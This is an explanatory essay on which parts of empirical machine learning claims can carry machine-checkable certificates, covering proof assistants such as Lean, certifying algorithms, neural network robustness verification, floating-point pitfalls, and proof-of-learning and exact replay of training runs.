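# Why most empirical claims in machine learning cannot be reduced to a checkable certificate

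## Small trusted checkers and the parts of an empirical claim

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or another program writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the assistant confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The outcome does not depend on who wrote the proof, so mathematicians can accept results that nobody has read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, written as roughly 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

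Most results in machine learning are experimental. Researchers build a system, measure it and draw a conclusion. Some parts of that conclusion can come with a file that a small program reads and accepts or rejects. The reasons this works so well in mathematics help show which parts.

### From Automath to Lean

The Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn began to think about a formal checker for proofs around 1967. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call the resulting language, Automath, the first theorem prover that actually worked. A human wrote an Automath text line by line, and each line introduced an assumption, a definition or an axiom. Proof steps counted as definitions because each one named the proof of some statement. A program then tested whether each line was correct given the lines before it. L.S. van Benthem Jutting translated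 an entire analysis textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into Automath. Only 26 of the translation's more than a thousand lines introduce axioms, so a sceptic who trusts the program can find everything that Jutting took without proof in those 26 lines.

The program sometimes got stuck checking whether two long expressions meant the same thing. To get around this, de Bruijn let the person writing the proof add an intermediate lemma, which shifted work from the checker to that person. The same shift recurs wherever people use certificates.

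Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later turned the division of labour into a requirement. A proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if it outputs proofs that a small, independently written program can verify. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes two things called "the proof": the script that the author types, full of high-level instructions such as "simplify this", and the proof object, the long low-level derivation that the assistant produces from the script. The checker checks only the proof object, testing whether every step applies one of a small number of logical rules. A proof object can take up megabytes while the checker stays short. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts the core of one assistant, HOL Light, at several hundred lines.

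In computer science, the *prover* makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the *verifier* checks the claim with fewer resources. The evidence is a *certificate* if a simple program, the *trusted checker*, can use it to confirm the claim without trusting the prover. A checking procedure is *sound* if it rejects false claims, either always or with a stated probability, and *complete* if it accepts true claims that an honest prover presents properly. With a sound checker, the search for a proof can use any method, including guesswork and language models, because a mistake in the search can make the check fail but cannot get a false claim accepted.

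Not every proof assistant produces a certificate. Proof objects take up a lot of memory, so in the 1970s Robin Milner designed an alternative, the LCF architecture, in which only a protected core of the program can create theorems and the system discards the proof steps afterwards. A sceptic then has to trust the core, because no proof remains for a second program to check. Paulson, a developer of the LCF-style assistant Isabelle, treats this as a rival to the de Bruijn criterion, while *QED at Large* (2020) lists Isabelle/HOL among the systems that satisfy it. Lean does let other programs recheck its proofs. Its logic is a slight modification of that of the older assistant Coq, and so descends indirectly from Automath.

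Small checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the core program that does the checking. The bug let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including false ones, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, built a proof that exploited both. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* concludes that cross-checking still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but only for users with current versions of both programs.

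Many checkers are now available for cross-checking Lean proofs. In November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 entries in languages from Rust to COBOL and ran them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97. It rechecked Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics, in about 34 minutes of processor time, while the fastest independent checker took about one minute. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of a checker correct inside Lean itself and found another soundness bug in the process.

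### Programs that prove their own answers

This pattern also works outside pure mathematics. With *proof-carrying code*, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe to run, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built a version for the Sparc processor. Each proof shows that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes outside a permitted range of memory. The recipient has to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code, compared with between 50,000 and 200,000 for the Java virtual machines that were usually used at the time to run untrusted programs.

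Most of those 2,700 lines, about 1,865, state the theorem rather than check its proof. They define how numbers encode Sparc instructions, what each instruction does to the machine, and what "safe" means. Appel and colleagues have to count these lines as trusted, because a wrong definition would lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

A *certifying algorithm* is a program that returns a witness along with its answer. Suppose a user wants to know whether every point in a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, can be painted red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns the colouring, which the user can confirm by checking each line once. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Such a loop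 can't be coloured this way because the colours have to alternate along it, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need the colour opposite to its own. The user only has to confirm that the loop is in the graph, is closed and has an odd number of lines. According to Mehlhorn, a simple modification of the standard algorithm produces these witnesses.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the principle around 1995 for LEDA, their software library, after early releases contained a faulty program that declared some planar graphs (ones that can be drawn without crossing lines) non-planar. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) describes LEDA's 330-line program for finding the largest possible matching in a graph, a set of lines no two of which share an endpoint. Formally verifying that program seemed likely to take one person several years. Its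 checker is far shorter, and the developers had thought it too simple to be wrong. When researchers tried to verify the checker, they found that it never tested whether the lines of the proposed matching belonged to the graph.

### What a certificate needs

Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *w* for the witness. Let φ(*x*) be the condition that a proper input meets, ψ(*x*, *y*) the statement that *y* is a correct answer for *x*, and *W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) the test that the checker carries out. Abdulaziz and colleagues require that

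φ(*x*) ∧ *W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) → ψ(*x*, *y*).

If the input is proper and the witness passes the test, the answer is correct. This implication makes the check sound, and somebody has to prove it once, for all inputs.

The formula assumes that the statement ψ is precise enough to be either true or false, and that the witness is finite, so a program can read all of it. The test should also take little computation, though how little is a matter of degree. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats the advice that checking time should preferably grow only linearly with the length of the input. *GraphTrials* (2024) acknowledges that the usual requirements of an easy check and a simple justification are vague.

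A certificate depends mainly on the theorem that connects its finite witness to all the cases nobody inspects. For example, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to colour a graph of 100 points with two colours, but if the graph contains a loop of three lines, every one of them gives the same colour to two joined points. Without such a theorem, even a large amount of evidence is not a certificate, though it may be persuasive.

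### Claim, artefact and verdict

Even in mathematics, a checker does not cover the step from what a paper asserts to what the machine runs. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes three objects in every machine check. The *claim* is what the author asserts in the paper, in words, formulas and tables. The *artefact* is what the machine runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. The *verdict* is what the tool outputs, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A reliable tool secures only the step from artefact to verdict.

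Their small worked example shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the claim it is meant to express. The claim was that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*) for non-negative *x* is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788. Lean proved the claim false when "0.37" was read as exactly 37/100, and true when it was read as a rounded figure. Both proofs are correct, but no software can determine which reading the author intended.

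For proofs from an untrusted source, *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends that the user write the theorem statement in a separate trusted file. A tool then compares that statement with what the submitted proof establishes. The documentation lists human error in the trusted file as a remaining risk.

Mathematics has this gap too, but it differs in kind from the one in empirical research. A mathematician closes it by comparing two texts, the informal statement and the formal one. Paulson considers the gap a fairly small worry in mathematics, where the definitions come ready-made, but a major one when someone formalises a real-world problem, because the fit between a formal definition and the world is inherently imprecise. Eigner and colleagues give statistics as an example. When two independent statistics packages agree, the arithmetic is right for that data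 and analysis plan, but the plan itself may still be wrong. Eigner and colleagues list empirical claims that need validation against data among those their tools do not cover.

### One claim, five links

*Training* adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does well on example data. The *loss* measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and training reduces it. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. A *held-out test set* is a set of examples that researchers keep out of training to estimate performance on new data. A *benchmark* is a shared set of test problems with a fixed scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their models.

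Suppose a research group claims that *training method A makes language models reason better than method B*. The group trained one model with each method and tested the two final checkpoints on a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning problems. The model from method A solved 712 and the model from method B solved 684. Five links connect the training runs to the claim.

The *run* link is the assertion that the group trained the two models as described, with this data, code and seed, and ended up with these checkpoints. The *score* link is the assertion that the checkpoints solve 712 and 684 of the problems under the stated marking rule. Both concern computations that have finished, so a certificate is possible in principle. If the computation is exactly repeatable, the data, code and seed form a crude certificate, because the verifier can use them to repeat everything. That is prohibitively expensive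 for a large model. Proof-of-learning, in which the prover hands over intermediate checkpoints for spot checks, is one attempt to reduce the cost. Even a perfect certificate for both links would not cover runs that the group made and left out of the paper.

The *sampling* link extends the claim beyond the finished computation, to whether a lead of 28 problems would recur with fresh problems and fresh seeds. That depends on a population, most of which nobody has written down or run. Statistics offers a partial substitute for the missing witness. If the problems are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is drawn separately from the same source, a theorem limits how often chance alone produces so large a lead. A proof assistant can check the theorem but not whether the problems are i.i.d., which is a fact about where they came from.

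The *design* link concerns causes. The group may have spent weeks tuning the settings for method A and an afternoon tuning those for method B. The scores would still be correct, and method A might lead with every new seed, even if the method itself did not cause the lead. A claim that method A caused the gain is a claim about what would have happened if only the method had been different, and a person has to decide what to hold fixed. Researchers probe this with *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Each ablation is another finished computation and could carry its own certificate for run and score, but no certificate shows that the researchers chose the right ablations.

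The last link, the *construct* link, runs from "solves more of these problems" to "reasons better". A model might succeed because it saw similar problems in training, or because the answer format gives something away. The link therefore depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the concept it is said to measure. If the group defined reasoning as the score on this benchmark, a machine could check the link immediately, but only because a claim about the score would have replaced the claim about reasoning. Appel and colleagues needed 1,005 lines to define what Sparc instructions do, and they could compare those lines with the specification of a real processor, whereas reasoning has no specification to compare a benchmark with.

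A scaling claim predicts the loss of a large model by extrapolating a formula fitted to the losses of much smaller ones. Until somebody trains the large model, there is no run to certify. An interpretability claim is a proposed explanation of a network's inner workings, for example that a certain group of units detects negation. A checker could confirm every recorded activation of those units, but "detects negation" might still be the wrong description of what they do.

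## Machine learning results that a proof checker can certify

Some machine learning papers prove theorems or present an object that anyone can inspect. A certificate can cover these results completely, or nearly so, because they involve no sampling, no choice of comparison and no vague concept.

### Theorems about learning

Statistical learning theory studies how far a model's error on its training examples can differ from its error on new examples from the same source. Its results are theorems, so a proof assistant can check them. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves one of the standard results in Lean. The theorem concerns a *hypothesis class*, the set of all functions that a learning method could return. UD is the largest difference, across all functions in the class, between a function's average loss on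 *n* examples and its true average loss over the whole source. An upper bound on UD therefore limits this difference for whichever function the method returns.

The limit depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, written *R*, which measures how well its functions can fit pure noise. To calculate it, attach a random plus or minus sign to each example, find the function whose losses line up best with the signs, and average the result over all signs and samples. A class that can match any pattern of signs could also memorise its training data. If no loss exceeds *b* in size, then

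P(UD ≥ 2*R* + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²*n* / 2*b*²).

With 10,000 examples and *b* = 1, for instance, UD exceeds 2*R* by 0.03 or more with a probability of at most about 1.1%.

The proof adds an imaginary second sample and randomly swaps examples between the two. The swaps produce the random signs, and it follows that UD is at most 2*R* on average. Replacing one example changes UD by at most 2*b*/*n*, so McDiarmid's inequality gives the exponential limit. The inequality holds because a quantity that depends only a little on each of many independent examples is rarely far from its average.

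Lean confirms all of this from the theorem's premises, which require that the functions be bounded and measurable and that the sample come from a *product measure*, the formal way of saying that the data are drawn i.i.d. Sonoda and colleagues build the product measure into their definition of a sample, so Lean never tests whether real data fit it.

Other parts of the theory are also being formalized. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) gives exact formulas, checked in Lean, for the number of mistakes that even the best possible learner makes in the worst case when learning an unknown interval. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built about 30,000 lines of Lean for a sharper family of error bounds, which depend only on functions close to the best one. They planned the proofs and an AI coding agent wrote them, over about 500 hours of supervised work. They found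 that textbooks routinely skip steps, often ones about whether a quantity is measurable, which it must be to have a well-defined probability or average.

That omission can matter. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Textbooks state that a class with finite VC dimension is learnable, meaning that a learner with enough examples will probably be approximately correct. The usual proof uses the probability that *some* function in the class does noticeably worse on a second sample than on the first, and for an uncountably infinite class this event may have no well-defined probability. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of VC dimension one with a learner that always fits its training examples perfectly and still fails to learn. The theorem therefore needs a premise about measurability.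 Gupta (2026) showed in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* that a weaker premise than earlier work required is enough, and checked the main results in Lean. Real networks don't have this problem, because a network of fixed size stored in a computer has only finitely many possible weight settings.

Authors can also leave a premise unproved on purpose, if they mark it. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) comes with Lean proofs and a record of where the formal statements differ from the prose. The proofs assume one lemma, except in its smallest case, which Lean checks directly.

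### Objects and counterexamples

A newly discovered algorithm can be its own certificate. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme that takes seven. Such a scheme is a list of products, each multiplying a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. A proof checker can verify the scheme by expanding the brackets and comparing every coefficient with the one in the definition of matrix multiplication. There are *n*⁶ coefficients to compare for *n*×*n* matrices, or 64 in the 2×2 case.

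In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. Verifying the scheme means checking 4,096 coefficients, each a sum of 48 terms, and the check is the same however the system found the scheme. It doesn't show that 47 multiplications are too few. It also doesn't show that the scheme runs faster on a real chip, because somebody has to measure the speed.

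Claims that something exists have the same structure. The weights are the witness for a claim that some network with under a million weights labels 99% of a given test set correctly. For a claim that some input makes a model fail, the witness is that input, and anyone with the model can check the claim by running the model on it.

This works well for an image classifier, where "fail" can mean that the label changes. For a chatbot that "gives dangerous advice", a person or another model has to judge the answer, so the claim again depends on the construct link. Chatbots also usually generate their answers partly at random, so a single bad answer shows only that the model can produce it, and others can reproduce the failure only if the claim specifies the random seed. One example provides almost no evidence about how often the model fails.

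### Every input in a range

It's much harder to show that *no* input in some range makes a model fail. A classifier is *robust* at an image *x* if it gives every image within a distance ε of *x* the same label as *x*. There are usually far too many such images to test individually, so researchers have written programs that either find a violating image or prove that none exists. They call these programs verifiers, although they act as provers.

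Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network whose output is *y* = *f*₂ + 2*f*₃, where *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the outputs of two such units. Can *y* ever be −1 or less? A certificate that it can't is a list of multipliers, one for each equation that describes the network. Here it is enough to multiply the output equation by −1 and all the others by 0, which leaves

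*y* − *f*₂ − 2*f*₃ = 0.

Since *f*₂ and *f*₃ are never negative, if *y* is at most −1, the left side is too, so it can't equal 0. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution.

A whole ReLU network isn't linear, so the search program splits the problem into two cases, one where a unit is on and one where it is off, and splits again where necessary. The certificate becomes a tree with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch, and in the worst case it doubles in size with each additional unit. Isac and colleagues shrank such certificates by an average of 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, by deleting intermediate facts that weren't needed to derive the final contradictions. Checking became 30% to 88% faster, but the search took 7% to 20% longer.

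The certificates come from Marabou, a search program that *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extended to record its reasoning. In the original tests, the checker failed to reach a contradiction on 77 branches, so the certificates exposed answers that users would otherwise have had to take on trust. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker also has a weakness, because it is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement checker for the same proof trees, backed by theorems proved in the proof assistant Imandra.

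Most of the field still works without certificates of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track. It gave a counterexample for 1,182 and reported "no violation" for 1,982. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. The organisers describe certificates for "no violation" only as a longer-term goal. They counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from an unfinished newcomer. These counts include only detected errors, since the right answer to a problem is usually unknown.

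*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tested popular verifiers on problems constructed to have known answers. The tests revealed several faults involving numerical tolerances and a programming bug.

The searches are also expensive. In preparation for the competition, α,β-CROWN tried 60,000 robustness problems on six image classifiers, and 2,994 of them remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. One of the classifiers labels 83.54% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set correctly. The tool could confirm that 66.04% keep their correct label when every colour value may shift by up to 2/255. That second figure is a rare case of a benchmark score that could come with a certificate for each image, though it holds only for the images in the test set. (For very small models, researchers have also proved limits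 on accuracy over all possible inputs.)

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Nearly all of these proofs treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. A property proved for the real-number network may therefore not hold when the network runs on a computer.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a formally verified program. The program calculates a number *L* that limits how fast the gap between the winning label's score and any other score can change as the image changes. If the gap at *x* is larger than *L* × ε, no image within ε of *x* can get a different label. Because the program overestimates *L*, one might expect the safety margin to absorb any rounding.

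Murray found pairs of inputs that the network labels differently even though the program had certified that it would label them the same, but only at tiny distances, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people use in practice, a search found no false certificate for ordinary test images on normally trained networks. Murray then altered a digit-recognition network by adding a million to the output of every unit in one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network labels differently. In a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

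The gap looks small for an honest developer, but it matters to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's calculations and behave differently in response. Every tool they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

Murray's remedy is to include a proven limit on the rounding error in the condition for a certificate. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks the theory, but a separate, unverified Python program issues the certificates. Another approach is to analyse the network's code, including its rounding, with general tools for checking software. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), six such tools reached no conclusion on most problems within 15 minutes, and 3% of their verdicts were wrong.

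Rounding complicates counterexamples too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rule only when a small tolerance was allowed, so in principle one tool could prove that no violation existed while another got credit for finding one. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues chose a single reference program for running every counterexample. If the output misses the stated condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the example doesn't count against tools that gave the opposite answer. They call this a compromise, because a borderline example can still pass on one machine and fail on another.

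### Checking an inference without checking its premises

An empirical paper also contains reasoning from data and assumptions to a conclusion, which a proof assistant can check. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, built a system in which an AI agent proposes a model of a problem, states its assumptions and proves the answer in Lean. A person then reads the assumptions and the conclusion and accepts or rejects them. Two agents worked separately on four tasks and ended with accepted proofs for all of them. The table gives the number of lines in each proof and, in brackets, the number that a person had to read.

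| Task | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the next ball from a box | 363 (23) | 289 (24) |
| Fish population of a lake | 428 (97) | 207 (39) |
| When to salt heating water | 329 (41) | 273 (27) |
| Cooling time of a cup of coffee | 115 (25) | 273 (16) |

The ball task shows what those few lines contain. A box held 50 balls, each black or white. Someone drew ten without putting any back, and all ten were black. In comparable boxes, black balls make up 75% of the total on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. How likely is the next ball to be black?

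The question can't be answered as it stands. Both agents assumed that each draw picks uniformly from the balls that remain. They also needed the full distribution of black balls across boxes, of which the task gives only the mean and the spread, and both assumed a *beta-binomial* distribution. This is the distribution that results if each box first gets its own probability of black, drawn from a bell-like or skewed curve with two parameters *a* and *b*, and that probability then decides the colour of each ball. The mean requires *a*/(*a* + *b*) = 0.75. With *s* = *a* + *b*, the spread requires

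0.75 × 0.25 × (*s* + 50) / (50(*s* + 1)) = 0.1²,

so *s* = 28.4, *a* = 21.3 and *b* = 7.1. Ten black draws add 10 to *a*, and the answer is 31.3/38.4, or 313/384, about 82%.

Suppose instead that out of every 24 boxes, 19 contain 40 black balls, three contain 30 and two contain 25. The mean and standard deviation are the same, but the answer falls to about 75%. If 19 contain 35 black balls, three contain 45 and two contain 50, it rises to about 93%. Lean could check a proof of any of these answers, but we would need to know how the boxes were filled to favour one of them.

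The more realistic tasks left more room for such choices. For the lake, one agent proved that the expected number of fish is between 5,870 and 5,880 under its main assumptions, and between 17,000 and 17,100 if fish are harder to detect. The other agent, with its own model, calculated a mean of about 3,388, which Lean did not certify. Medvedev and colleagues count both as correct answers, which is fair if "correct" means that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Four small tasks also provide little evidence of how well a reviewer would spot a bad assumption in a real research paper.

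*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024), an older tool, does something similar for statistical tests. Programmers write down, next to each test in their code, the conditions that the test requires. For a t-test, which is used to judge whether a population's mean differs from a given value, the programmer must state that the data come from a normally distributed population, that no earlier test was run, and that the mean could lie on either side of the value. If a condition is missing, the check fails and the tool shows which one.

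StatWhy can also catch a common form of cheating. One sample program runs the same test on two datasets and reports the lower of the two p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect). StatWhy rejects this and accepts the sum of the two p-values as an upper limit. But it checks only the tests in the program, so a researcher who ran other tests earlier can still declare that there were none. Kawamoto and colleagues also say that nobody can prove that the population is normally distributed, and that the written condition is there to remind analysts to judge this for themselves.

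### When a premise turns out to be false

In 2026 a group of theorems about language models lost their premise, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Roughly, SETH holds that for logic puzzles with long enough clauses, no method does much better than trying every combination of true and false. The theorems concern *attention*, the step in which a language model compares every piece of a text with every other piece. The standard method takes quadratic time, meaning four times as long when the text doubles in length, and theorists wanted to know whether a faster method exists. In 2023, for example, Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm can closely approximate attention in substantially less than quadratic time once the input numbers may exceed a certain size.

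In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted a weaker hypothesis that follows from SETH, and therefore SETH itself, with a proof that Lean checked. The attention theorems have the form "if SETH holds, then fast attention is impossible", so they remain true, and Lean would still accept a proof of one. But because their premise is false, they no longer give any reason to believe that fast attention is impossible. They don't show that it is possible either.

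Such proofs turn a fast algorithm for attention into a fast algorithm for some other problem, and that conversion is valid even if SETH is false. If someone shows without relying on SETH that the other problem is hard, the limit on attention holds too.

### Can proofs reach the physical world?

Some researchers want to apply this kind of reasoning well beyond networks and algorithms. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only dependable way to control AI systems far more capable than people. They want drones, chips and DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety. A related programme, guaranteed safe AI, combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a proof that the AI system meets the specification within the model.

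Critics mostly accept the proofs but doubt the model of the world behind them. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful would require a definition of harm and a reliable prediction of what a new virus does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life. Critics also point out that engineers used formal tools to rule out certain design errors in the software of the Mars lander that carried the Perseverance rover, but nobody had a proof that the lander would land. Even when a machine comes with a proof, its owner still has to check whether the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

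Advocates reply that engineers can design new systems with proof in mind, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. They say that physics already has very accurate laws for everyday conditions, that each branch of engineering has its own tested models, and that AI can take over the laborious proof writing. Omohundro's nearer-term aims are narrower than the slogans: software without security holes, sound cryptography, and hardware that limits which programs it will run.

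The disagreement is sharpest over specifications. The claim that a program never writes outside its own memory is only about the program, but the claim that it never causes damage anywhere depends on every other system it might touch, including faults that nobody has discovered yet. Making proofs easier to produce helps a great deal with the first kind of claim but hardly at all with the second, because we lack an accurate description of those other systems. Even an ordinary chip's arithmetic caused a verified program to issue false certificates. Murray could fix that because a published standard specifies how chips round, but no comparable standard exists for a human body.

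## Proof-of-learning and the replay of training runs

Most machine learning papers report on trained models, and readers usually have only the authors' word that the training happened as described. Repeating the whole run with the same data, code and seed is too expensive for a large model. Even an honestly reported run may not reproduce exactly, because the same program can give slightly different numbers on a different chip. Since 2021 researchers have looked for ways to check a run without repeating all of it, and to tell whether a mismatch is a sign of dishonesty.

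### Logging a run and repeating parts of it

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the computer takes a small *batch* of examples and calculates the *gradient*, which shows how the loss on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If *W*ₜ stands for the weights after *t* steps, *L*ₜ for the loss on the next batch and η for the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the move, the simplest version of the rule is

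*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − η∇*L*ₜ(*W*ₜ).

The right-hand side contains everything that determines the step, so a verifier who has the current weights, the batch and the settings can repeat any step without repeating the ones before it. In practice a checkpoint has to hold more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the running averages of past gradients that most modern training methods use, the state of the random number generator, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule. Leaving out any of these can change the steps that follow.

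In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this into a protocol. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model, and to check work that a model's owner hands out to untrusted computers. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. The prover also logs which examples went into each batch, a fingerprint of those examples and the settings for each step. The verifier then does the following:

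1. Check the starting weights. If the prover claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own, because otherwise a thief could present stolen weights as a lucky starting point.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and pick the largest moves in each *epoch* (one pass through the training data).
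3. For each of these moves, load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the *k* steps with the logged batches and settings, and measure the distance between the result and the prover's next checkpoint.
4. Accept the log if no distance exceeds a tolerance δ.

If the prover saves ten checkpoints per epoch and the verifier checks one move between checkpoints per epoch, the verifier repeats a tenth of the training. Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest moves because honest training tends to move in small steps and they expected a forger's errors to be easiest to detect in large ones.

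### Why honest replays differ

Chips round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combine the partial sums. The split depends on the number and size of the chip's computing units, so two types of GPU can add the same numbers in different orders. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), even the same hardware can give different results when its low-level schedule changes.

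The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because every step starts from the result of the previous one. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. They compared the error with the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. The error never exceeded about 0.001 of that distance when they repeated single steps, but it reached 0.97 when they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. A software setting that forces deterministic operations reduced the error only to 0.58, and it made training slower and the classifier less accurate.

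This is why the protocol compares short segments and needs a tolerance, δ. The check loses completeness if δ is so small that the verifier rejects honest provers whose chips add in a different order, and it loses soundness if δ is so large that the verifier accepts segments that nobody computed as described. Jia and colleagues argued that a forger who works backwards from the final weights needs at least as much computation as honest training. But they had no theorem covering every other way to produce a log, so a log that passes the original check is evidence of training but not a certificate. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers did find logs that pass the check and take less computation than honest training.

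### Making the replay exact

If the prover and the verifier could get exactly the same numbers, they would not need a tolerance. They could also compare *commitments*, short cryptographic fingerprints of the data, instead of whole models. Nobody can feasibly find a different checkpoint with the same fingerprint, so once the prover has published the fingerprint, the verifier can detect any later change to the checkpoint, even to a single digit.

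Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made it possible for an auditor to replay a training run exactly on a different chip by recording how the trainer's chip rounded. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of every layer of the network to 32 bits. Two chips usually disagree only in the last few of the 64 bits, so both round to the same 32-bit number. But when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round up and the other down, so the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it.

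Replays of an image classifier with 23 million weights and of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, matched the original runs exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, although the trainer had logged an entry for tens or hundreds of millions. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. Auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as usual training because the auditor repeats the entire run. If the final fingerprints differ, the trainer and auditor compare earlier ones, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then needs to examine only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint.

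The client has to trust that at least one of the auditors is honest. A dishonest trainer could also try to influence the model by recording false rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that there is little room for this manipulation because so few values are close enough to the halfway point, but they don't prove it.

Another way to get identical results is to fix the order of the additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that does this. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a long sum. RepOps lets the chip calculate different entries in parallel but makes it add the terms of each entry one after the other. With RepOps, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on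 the smaller T4.

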